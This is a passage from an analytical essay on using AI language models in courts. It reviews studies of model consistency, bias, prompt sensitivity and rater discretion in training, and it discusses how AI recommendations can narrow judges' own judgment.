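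In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, GPT-5 followed the law every time, whether it was applying a rule or a standard. The human judges were inconsistent, and some got the facts or the law wrong. They followed the law slightly more often under the rule, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The experiment counted any departure from the law as the researchers read it as an "error." Posner and Saran took that definition from the original experiment, but warned that when the law is a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion that the standard gives. GPT-5's perfect record therefore means different things under the rule and under the standard. A judge who misapplies a rule about where the injury happened has usually made a plain error, which a good assistant would catch. Under a standard of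 "most significant" connection, the expected answer might be only one of the permitted ones, in which case a model that always gives it has turned the standard into a rule.

The experiments offer little evidence that human judges break rules for good reasons. If judges departed from the law to avoid harsh results, their departures should mostly have helped the more sympathetic party. Sympathy did influence the 31 judges in the war crimes case, but Klerman and Spamann found no sign of it among 61 judges. Their experiment used eight versions of the case, so only seven or eight judges saw each one, and it could easily have missed a modest effect.

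In a lecture in April 2026, Posner argued that the models are formalist because they learn law from its "official story", the reasons that judges give in written opinions. Judges justify their results there by rules and precedents and leave out much of what may have influenced them. He was sceptical that AI would replace judges, and he was most attached to human judgment in very close cases, where he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

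The ValuePrism results suggest that a model, unlike a coin flip, would decide the same way almost every time, which would be fairer between defendants. In the same remark, Posner also makes a separate point about having a person to argue with, which is close to the argument from answerability. Posner and Saran make a similar point at the end of the introduction to the first of the two papers, where they write that whether the model judged better or worse may depend less on progress in AI than on "jurisprudential questions that have stumped scholars for centuries".

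### Rigid and ungrounded judgments

Both of those experiments compare a model with a group of judges on a single case. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which way models go wrong across 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote up three judgments: the court's actual decision, one that applies the statute rigidly and ignores the circumstances, and an "ungrounded" one that responds to the story but rests on legal grounds that the record doesn't support.

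In an invented example, a mother steals baby formula. A rigid judgment imposes the statute's usual fine. An ungrounded judgment acquits her on the grounds that no decent court would punish a mother. The real court convicts her but imposes no penalty because of her situation.

The researchers gave each model the evidence, the candidate statutes and some comparable precedents, but not the charge or the outcome. They then checked which of the three judgments the model's result came closest to, based on the type of outcome and the length of any sentence. Converted from percentages into numbers of cases, the results for the 128 test cases were:

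| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The top four are commercial models, and the bottom three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tu and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to fail by relying on unsupported grounds, while frontier models tend to fail by falling back on the statute's default. They measure this by subtracting the number of ungrounded misses from the number of rigid ones and dividing by the total number of misses. For GPT-5.6, the result is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75, on a scale from −1 to +1.

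The stronger models were less rigid, though that score is easy to misread as showing the opposite. The four commercial models gave rigid results in 39 of 512 attempts (about 8%), and the three open-weight models did so in 60 of 384 (about 16%). The stronger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but they reduced ungrounded mistakes much further, so most of their remaining mistakes are rigid. With only eight misses for GPT-5.6 and 12 for Gemini, that pattern is uncertain for any single model.

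JusticeAxis also treats the court's decision as the right one, so in a contested case a model fails if it makes a different choice that another competent court might have made. GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence in 85% of the cases, which is remarkable given how widely the judges in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment disagreed on identical files. The precedents supplied with each case may have pointed strongly to the answer. The model may also have recognised some cases from its training, because recordings of all of them were public, although the researchers changed the participants' names. Either explanation would make the test a poor guide to how a model uses discretion in an unfamiliar case.

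### What counts as reasonable

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared whole distributions of answers, which avoided having to choose a right one. They asked 26 models and 500 members of the public for numbers that the law leaves open, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removing them. For each of 25 such questions, about half of the people gave the figure they considered reasonable, and the others gave the figure they considered ideal. Each model answered the "reasonable" version of each question 20 times, at a temperature of 1.

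The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less than people's, and occasionally a model treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. The researchers had removed extreme answers, which would normally narrow the human spread more than the models', so the real difference in spread is probably larger than the one they found.

The models' answers were also more favourable to the government and to corporations than people's were, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic research. If the findings hold up, they illustrate the difference between noise and bias. Jurors who consulted such a model about a spill in a supermarket would disagree less, but the figure they agreed on would be slightly more favourable to the supermarket.

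Both the people and the models made snap judgments. People spent less than seven minutes on the 25 questions and a short form about themselves, or under 16 seconds a question. The researchers told the models to give a number without reasoning. Jurors hear evidence and then argue with eleven other people, so their answers might converge too.

### Rewording, long tasks and better advocates

Models look very consistent so far, but nearly all of this evidence comes from repeating questions word for word. Chandak and colleagues also tested three models on reworded cases. They rewrote the sentences relevant to the four principles, changing between 20% and 100% of the words while keeping the meaning. On average, fewer than 9% of the decisions changed at any level of rewriting, compared with 3% when they ran the original text again.

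When the researchers reversed the ethical meaning of those sentences, the share of changed choices rose to 23%. They take this as evidence that the models respond to substance more than to phrasing, which seems right. But the models kept their original choice in the other 77%. Some of those reversals may have strengthened the side the model already favoured, or changed a consideration that wasn't decisive, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the models took the new facts into account.

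Other researchers found much less stability. In 2024, a federal appeals judge consulted AI models about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, on the theory that models have read enough ordinary writing to know how people use such words. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that theory and found that small changes in a question's format could completely change a model's conclusion. The models' answers also matched people's answers poorly. A lawyer could try several formats and show the court only the answer that helped the client.

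The two studies probably found different results because the researchers changed different things. The ValuePrism team rewrote the facts but always offered the same two recommendations, while Purushothama and colleagues reworded the question. It is the same legal question whether one asks if a trampoline is landscaping or how far one agrees that it is not, but a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will answer the two versions differently. The models in the trampoline study also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

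On long tasks, models' answers vary even when the wording stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a test in which a researcher ran legal tasks 1,000 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings that should have made the answers as uniform as possible. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge. Consistency fell to 17–61% on complex tasks that required applying legal principles to new facts, and was below 26% for every model on complex research tasks.

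These results seem to contradict the near-zero entropy in ValuePrism because they used a much stricter standard. Two answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, and each complex task had several parts. If a task has five independent parts and a model handles each one in its usual way 90% of the time, it handles all five that way only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A draft ruling on the late filing has at least that many parts, such as the reason for the delay, the harm to the supplier and the earlier warning. Two judges who each asked for a full memo might therefore get the same recommendation for different reasons, and sometimes different recommendations. On simpler analysis tasks, the models were consistent 62–92% of the time. The researcher suggests splitting long requests into single questions, which would make the answers more uniform.

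The arguments a model reads can affect its decision, as can the wording. Suttle and Lillis designed an experiment to separate a model's view of a case from its response to the advocates. They chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. AI advocates of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides, and other models picked a winner after reading the facts and one argument from each side. Because the law and facts of each case stayed the same, any systematic change in the winner after a stronger advocate replaced a weaker one came from the advocacy. The researchers also swapped the order of the arguments, because a model may favour whichever side it reads first.

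Earlier research suggests that larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, are harder to persuade, and that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones. Contested cases are partly subjective, so a skilled advocate should have the most influence in them. Suppose a model excuses a builder's late filing in 95 of 100 runs when a good lawyer writes the brief, and in 40 of 100 when a poor one does. A court that tested the model only on the well-written brief would think it almost perfectly consistent. Human judges respond to good advocacy too, so a model's sensitivity counts against the model only if it is greater than theirs.

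Courts rarely receive the same file twice, so a model's consistency when a case is reworded matters more than its consistency when the same text is repeated. Treating like cases alike means giving two builders with the same excuse the same answer, even if different lawyers wrote their papers. The models in ValuePrism still did well when cases were reworded. In a case that splits physicians 18–7, two physicians chosen at random disagree 42% of the time, whereas rewording the case changed fewer than 9% of the models' decisions. For a choice between two fixed options, replacing many advisers with one model would probably remove most of the variation.

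The legal evidence gives much less reason to expect consistent answers when the question can take several forms, or when the judge wants a full analysis. A judge who runs the same prompt twice and gets the same recommendation learns only that the model is consistent on that wording. It would be more informative to reverse the question, or have a better advocate rewrite the weaker side's brief, and ask again. If the recommendation changed, the judge would at least know that it had depended on the presentation.

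## Who holds the discretion when a model settles the case

If every judge in Los Angeles followed the same model on late filings, it would no longer matter whether a builder's case went to Judge Alvarez or Judge Brandt. Deciding the case would still involve discretion, because the rule would still require only "good cause", and the outcome would still depend on how heavily the emergency surgery counted against the earlier warning. The law doesn't set those weights, so they would have to come from somewhere else.

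### Conservation of judgment

The law professors Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that value judgments don't disappear from hard constitutional cases when a judge uses a language model. They move to another person or another stage of the decision, which the two professors call the "law of conservation of judgment". The argument goes roughly like this:

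1. Text and precedent leave some constitutional cases open, and lawyers disagree about which method of interpretation should settle them.
2. A model that gives an answer has in effect followed some method, even if nobody specified one.
3. The method depends on which model the judge uses, how the judge words the question and which documents go in.
4. Choosing any of these can therefore choose the outcome, whether or not the judge realises it.
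5. Relying on a model at all is also a choice, and judges are more likely to make it if they like the model's usual results.

The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden asked two models whether it stopped the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's house. GPT-4o answered that it didn't, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude 3 Opus answered that it did, because the amendment covers any agent of the government. If a judge had relied on one of these models, the ruling would have depended on which one the court used. Dworkin would say that one of the models was wrong, but the judge would still need a way to tell which.

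Coan and Surden also gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two famous Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action. This time the models agreed with each other on every prompt, but changing the prompt changed the result. With no method specified, both held that all bans on abortion before a fetus is viable were unconstitutional. When told to apply the Constitution's original public meaning, both held the opposite. Both returned to their first answer when given a longer description of the same method, which allowed judges to use precedent where the original meaning was unclear. Under that description, a meaning was clear only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. The scholar whose work Coan and Surden used puts the threshold somewhere between 60% and 90%.

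Both models also reversed their answers every time the professors gave them standard counterarguments. This was a small demonstration with models from 2024, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. But a better model's answer will still depend on the prompt, since the model would follow the judge's chosen method more faithfully.

"Conservation" is too strong a word, though. Coan and Surden admit that the analogy with physics is rough and that nobody can measure the amount of judgment in a legal system. If one model replaces the separate habits of 600 judges, hundreds of choices become one. Sometimes nobody makes the choice. Probably no engineer at either company ever decided whether a governor counts as a soldier. The two models probably differed by accident, so a question the law had left to a judge was settled as a side effect of training.

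### The trampoline case

Judge Kevin Newsom's experiment with chatbots shows how these choices arise in the Eleventh Circuit case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, had set a trampoline into the ground in a family's garden. A girl fell and hit her face on the wooden board around it, and her father sued Snell. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only "landscaping".

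Newsom found no single test in the several dictionaries he tried. The work in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why. Eventually he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and it replied that the word covers changes to the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it could be.

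Newsom later concluded that only the first question was appropriate, because models are good at describing how people use words and he didn't want them applying a word to the facts of a case. The first question also leaves much more for the judge to do. By choosing between the two, a judge decides how much of the case the model will settle.

The choice of model also mattered. ChatGPT's reply would have helped Snell, but Google's Bard answered the second question with a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one that didn't, and added, "There is no right or wrong answer." Bard's reply would have left the decision to the judge.

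The choice of which documents to consider mattered most. On his insurance application, Snell had ticked "No" when asked whether he built or installed recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so the court ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. Neither chatbot was given the application, so even a perfect answer to Newsom's question could have pointed to the wrong result.

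Newsom wanted judges to consider using chatbots alongside dictionaries, not to let chatbots decide cases. He argued that this might involve less discretion than current practice, in which judges choose among dictionary definitions and rarely explain how. He printed all his questions and the full answers in an appendix, and recommended that other judges do the same.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) reply that using a model draws attention to a judge's subjective choices without removing them. They agree that dictionaries don't remove those choices either. For example, in 2022 a Florida judge struck down a mask mandate on public transport after choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation", cleaning things and keeping them clean. Pruss and Allen also cite the legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who object that too little is known about models' training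 data and the effects of human feedback to treat models' answers as evidence of ordinary speech.

This criticism weakens Newsom's claim about reducing discretion more than his case for disclosure. Anyone who reads his appendix can see that Bard gave a less certain answer than ChatGPT. Other researchers can also test his method, which they can't do with a judge's private reaction to some photographs. Purushothama and colleagues did test it, and found that changing a question's format could reverse a model's conclusion.

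### The people who label the answers

Human feedback, which worried Lee and Egbert, is one of the main sources of a model's priorities. Typically, a developer shows raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then trains a "reward model" to predict their choices, and trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For one early dataset, Anthropic "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

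*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the raters' freedom "alignment discretion". A rater comparing two replies to a worried patient may have to weigh accuracy against reassurance, with no instruction about which matters more. Hart's judge is in a similar position, with several principles and no agreed ranking of them.

The researchers' measures start from a simple score. For each pair of answers, a principle *c* favours the second answer (*P*(*c*) = 1), the first (−1) or neither (0), and a rater *a* gets a score *P*(*a*) in the same way. The principles are in consensus if at least one has a preference and none disagree. They conflict if two favour different answers, and they are indifferent if none has a preference. A rater needs discretion in the last two situations but not in the first, so the researchers call it arbitrary to go against a consensus:

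arbitrariness(*a*) = Pr( *P*(*a*) × *P*(*c*) = −1 for some *c* | consensus, *P*(*a*) ≠ 0 )

When two principles *c* and *d* conflict, the "supremacy" of *c* is the share of cases in which the rater sides with it:

supremacy(*c* over *d*) = Pr( *P*(*a*) × *P*(*c*) = 1 | *P*(*c*) × *P*(*d*) = −1, *P*(*a*) ≠ 0 )

They then give each principle a weight *w*, in the way that chess ratings are calculated, so that the weights predict these shares as closely as possible:

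supremacy(*c* over *d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*(*c*) − *w*(*d*))))

If a rater sides with "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" 75% of the time when the two conflict, the gap between the two principles' weights should be about 1.1. The "discrepancy" between two raters is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders.

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public AI safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on writing chatbot rules with public input, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. The table compares the human raters' general preferences with those of several models.

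| Who chose between the answers | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with humans, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with humans, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
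| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the human results, because the raters hadn't worked from these 21 principles and some may have had good reasons that the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favoured. Its score of under 1% mostly means it agreed with itself, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

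Raters resolved the conflicts in a pattern that no instructions had set. In HH-RLHF, they gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This partly reflects the data, since Anthropic collected that part of the dataset to make models less harmful.

The raters' priorities didn't pass reliably to the finished models either. The 21 principles form 210 pairs. The Llama reward model reversed the raters' order in about 30 of them, and the language model in about 150. If that is right, the raters had little control over how the language model would settle a conflict. This result is uncertain, though, because the language model went against a consensus about two-thirds of the time in HH-RLHF, which is worse than chance. The researchers' method of asking for its preference may not have worked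 on a small model.

The more recent ValuePrism study of medical dilemmas suggests that models still weigh principles differently from one another. But it compared models with doctors rather than with the people who trained them, so it can't show where those weightings came from.

It would be hard to trace a model's approach to late filings back to any of these people. Few raters, if any, will have compared two rulings on a missed deadline. But if raters prefer sympathetic answers to strict ones in thousands of unrelated comparisons, the model may learn a general leniency that later helps the builder. The raters would then have influenced a choice the law gave to a judge, without knowing the choice existed.

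### From officials to software designers

Governments began moving discretion away from individual officials long before language models. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large public agencies where officials had once used ample discretion with each client. In some fields those officials had vanished, and systems analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but they asked who would control the designers' discretion and how difficult cases could get a fair hearing. In a 2020 follow-up, Zouridis and two colleagues were still asking about checks, balances and accountability.

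Suppose a statute gives grants to low-income households and doesn't mention lodgers. An official would have decided case by case whether a lodger's rent counts as income. A programmer automating the grants has to decide it once for everyone, often without consulting a lawyer. But a refused applicant's lawyer could in principle find the line of code and argue that it misreads the statute.

The shift that Bovens and Zouridis described left a written rule behind, but a language model contains no such line. Raters, engineers and the vendor's hidden instructions may all have affected how it treats the rent, possibly without anyone having considered the question. The agency also has less control over a commercial model than over its own software. It can tell its own programmer to change the code, whereas a court that dislikes how a commercial model treats late filings can add instructions or switch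 suppliers but usually can't retrain the model.

### The case for holding discretion centrally

None of this proves that the people who held the discretion before were better suited to it. Coan and Surden (2024) say in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, a shorter version of their argument, that they aren't arguing against the use of AI, and that judges' true motives are often opaque even to the judges themselves. Defenders of consistency can go further and argue that if somebody has to settle how much an earlier warning counts, it is better settled in one place, where other people can see the policy, test it and get it changed.

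Judge Brandt has never written down how much weight she gives a previous warning, and she may not know. Manchanda and colleagues had to reconstruct the Texas magistrates' formulas from thousands of past decisions. A developer can state in advance how a model should resolve such conflicts, and some developers already publish rules for their models. A court could also publish its own instructions to the model.

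The difference is greatest in testing. If about 600 judges shared 12,000 late-filing rulings a year equally, each would make 20. With 20 rulings, the margin of error on a judge's rate of excusing late filings is about 22 percentage points, so it could take years to show that one judge was unusually harsh. A tester could give a model 1,000 different files in an afternoon, which would bring the margin down to about three points. The tester could then change one fact, such as the earlier warning, and run all the files again. That wouldn't work with a judge, who would get tired and remember the first version.

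Correction is also easier in principle, since one change reaches every courtroom at once. Publishing a bad policy lets people criticise it, but somebody with the power to change it still has to want to. The 100-to-1 ratio between crack and powder cocaine in the American sentencing guidelines was public, but Congress rejected the sentencing commission's 1995 proposal to treat the two equally, and the ratio survived until 2010.

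Central discretion also gives anyone who wants to influence the results a single target. Newsom pointed out that AI companies may be parties to lawsuits. Even a well-tested policy needs someone with legal authority to adopt it, and a vendor doesn't have that authority.

### Checking a judge against precedent

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) suggests using a model's consistency to supervise judges rather than advise them. The public would first agree on the principles of legal reasoning the model should use, without knowing which side they would favour in any particular case. After a judge decided a case, the model would check whether the judge's reasoning plausibly extended the precedents. The aim is to catch judges who choose the result they want and justify it afterwards.

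In a second version, a classifier learns from past cases which facts lead to which outcomes and checks whether a new decision fits the trend. Caputo recognises that the obvious final step is to let the model decide cases, but thinks there may be "representational or humanistic reasons" to keep human judges.

The first version suits contested cases better. Excusing the late filing and refusing to are both plausible extensions of a "good cause" rule, so a well-designed checker would approve both. It would flag a judge who refused because the lawyer was rude on the telephone, but leave Alvarez and Brandt free to disagree.

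The classifier is closer to China's deviation warnings, and whoever sets its cutoff decides how much discretion judges have left. Suppose courts have excused 70% of similar delays, so the predicted probability of a refusal is 30%. If the software flags any ruling with a probability below 50%, it flags every refusal by Brandt, but if it flags only rulings below 10%, it flags neither judge.

Either version also needs a way to tell which similarities between cases matter, and Caputo accepts that any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways. Caputo hopes a model would be more objective about this because it isn't trying to reach a political result. But a model can lean to one side without political aims. Patel and colleagues found that models gave answers more favourable to corporations than the public did. The checker also has to allow for changes in the law. In 1969, the US Supreme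 Court replaced its "clear and present danger" test for restricting speech with a stricter one, and a checker trained on the earlier cases might well have flagged that decision as a mistake.

### What would have to be disclosed

The defence of central discretion depends on outsiders being able to see it. At a minimum, they would need:

- **The model and its settings.** Courts would have to name the exact version, publish the vendor's hidden instructions and announce any changes. Coan and Surden counted at least five versions of "GPT-4" in less than two years. They also warn that some products remember a user's earlier questions, so a judge who often asks about original meaning may start getting originalist answers without asking for them.
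- **The questions and documents.** This includes the versions that the judge tried and abandoned. Otherwise a judge could ask in five ways and publish only the most convenient answer.
- **How training handled conflicts between principles.** Buyl and colleagues want datasets to record raters' reasons, and want developers to report measures like theirs in the documents that accompany a model.
- **Test results on contested cases of the kind the court hears.** For late filings, these would show how often the model recommends each ruling, and how much that changes when the earlier warning is removed from the file.
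- **A way to object.** A losing party would need to know who can change the model's approach and how to ask them.

The test results are probably the most important. If the Llama result is even partly right, a developer could publish every rater's choice and still leave outsiders with a poor idea of how the finished model settles conflicts. But lawyers who learn from the tests exactly how a model responds can write their briefs to suit it. A court could reduce this problem by publishing the results but leaving the test files with an independent auditor.

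The California pilots are far from this. A builder in Los Angeles could find out which company sells the tool and which companies' models it runs on, but not how much weight the tool gives to a missed deadline.

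## How a recommendation narrows the judgment of the person advised

Even if the Los Angeles court published all of this about its tool, Judge Brandt would still open a draft order that excuses the builder's late filing and have to decide whether to sign it. Without the draft, she would have refused to excuse the late filing. Whether she still refuses depends on how advice affects the person who reads it. Psychologists have studied that for decades, but mostly with problems that have a right answer.

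### Discretion flattening

Discretion flattening, Schwartz's term for AI analysis that hides or narrows a judge's choices, can happen even when the analysis is correct. In her example, a tool finds the right authorities, summarises the facts correctly, sets out the factors on each side and recommends a result that the law permits. But the text leads so smoothly to its conclusion that a reader may think the factors alone determined it, when the result depended on weights the law doesn't supply.

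A recommendation can keep Judge Brandt from noticing that she has a choice. She reads that the surgery and the lack of harm amount to good cause, and signs without considering a refusal. Or she may know she could refuse, but start from the draft's framing, in which the surgery comes first and the earlier warning is a minor point, and not move far from it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure or proposal to pull later judgments towards it.

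Anchoring can affect judges. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges several hypothetical cases, including one about damages for a badly injured man. Some of the judges first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000. Judge Braswell, who discusses the study in an article for Thomson Reuters, warns that badly designed AI could make such framings harder to notice than ever. She also thinks that well-designed AI could help judges notice their own.

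Flattening differs from automation bias, in which people usually either miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it or act on a wrong suggestion. Better AI makes both mistakes rarer. But if a tool recommends one of three permitted rulings and Brandt adopts it, she has made neither mistake, and a more accurate tool would not have helped her. Schwartz suspects that flattening gets worse as AI improves, because an excellent draft gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

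A week earlier, in *The agentic referee* (2026), Schwartz had proposed a way to explore AI that helps decide cases while judges stay responsible for every decision, so she isn't arguing for keeping AI out of the courts.

### The comparison with a good brief

A lawyer's forceful brief or a clerk's memo can also make one result look inevitable to a judge. Schwartz argues that AI analysis differs because it carries the authority people give to machines. She cites *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), in which Logg, Minson and Moore found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

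That study gives her less support than she suggests. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A judge with a draft order is also a professional comparing a machine's recommendation with her own judgment.

Legal briefs differ from an AI memo because each side files one. The judge knows who paid for each brief, and the other side's lawyer has every reason to point out what it leaves out. A clerk's memo is a closer comparison because it is also presented as neutral. For one judge in one case, an AI memo may well be no worse than a clerk's. The clearest difference is that a clerk's memo reaches one judge, while the same model may draft memos for the whole court.

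### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, ran the best-known recent experiments on how people use AI advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from offloading, where people hand over one task but stay in charge of the reasoning, as they do with a calculator.

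Participants solved seven puzzles that tempt most people into a particular wrong answer. In the classic one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

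People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet people with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

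The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A better measure is the fall in accuracy. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat has no effect, the loss on puzzles where people consulted it was about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). That assumption seems reasonable, because in two later experiments people who rarely used the chatbot scored about the same as people without it.

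In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Under that limit, people working alone solved 32.6% of the puzzles, while regular users of the chatbot solved 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A judge with forty motions to decide in a day therefore stands to gain or lose a lot by using such a tool, depending on how reliable it is.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the unpaid group. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, far below the 64.2% they solved on their own. Judges rarely get feedback this quickly, and in a contested case there may be no correct answer to report.

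These results show that people adopted the chatbot's answers, but not that they stopped thinking, so "surrender" is a strong word for them. Someone who reads the explanation, checks it badly and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who never checks. The participants also weren't professionals deciding real cases. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) notes that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

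### Pathologists who gave their own reading first

Doctors seem harder to sway, at least once they have given their own answer. *iSight* (Leiby, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model trained to read tissue samples stained to reveal a particular protein. A pathologist has to judge where the stain is, how strong it is and how many cells it covers. Eight readers judged 200 images on all three questions, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own. Only three were senior pathologists, while four were residents and one was a fellow.

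Half of the images came from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection with reference labels. The readers initially disagreed with the AI 820 times on these images and switched to its answer in 27% of those cases. The rate was highest for the stain's location (34%) and lowest for the quantity (21%). The other half came from a Stanford database without reference labels. The readers disagreed with the AI 580 times on those images and switched to its answer in 19% of those cases.

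These rates aren't directly comparable with the 80% in the puzzle experiment, which includes people who would have given the chatbot's answer anyway. The pathology figures count only readers who had already recorded a different answer. Recording an answer first probably also made them more reluctant to change it. A judge who opens a finished draft before forming a view has no earlier answer to defend, so the draft may have more influence than these figures suggest.

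Judged against the reference labels, the readers would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. Their accuracy on location rose from 68% to 70%, while the AI alone scored 79%. The results for the other two questions were similar.

On the Stanford images, Leiby and colleagues could measure only how closely the readers agreed with one another. Agreement rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without reference labels, nobody can tell whether the readers corrected their mistakes or gave up reasonable readings. Judges' rulings in contested cases raise the same problem.

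### Pakistani judges with an AI assistant

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan, where *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani statutes and judgments, and training on how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT with only general training on technology and law, and the third got only that general training.

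Courts with more judges in the fully trained group resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found no decline in the quality of the writing. A classifier also flagged more text as AI-generated in opinions by judges who had the assistant, so some of the assistant's wording probably reached the final judgments.

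These results are good for litigants who have waited years for a ruling, but they are weak evidence about flattening. An appeals court normally upholds any ruling the law permits, and the court in the Barrett case said it would have upheld either ruling. So the appeal rate might not have changed even if JudgeGPT had nudged every judge towards leniency in contested cases.

The training may have partly protected the judges' discretion, because it shifted their use of AI away from open-ended legal questions and towards improving and summarising text. A judge who asks for help polishing a ruling has usually already made the decision.

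The public is unlikely to object if judges do defer too much to an algorithm. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. They rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. That gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed.

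### Risk scores in American courts

The longest record of judges working with algorithmic advice comes from American risk scores, and it mostly shows that judges often ignore the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine*.

Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool implied. Leniency towards young offenders may be a legitimate use of discretion, because many judges think youth reduces blame even though it raises the risk of reoffending, but the racial pattern has no comparable justification. The tool's influence also declined over time, whereas one would expect it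 to grow if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

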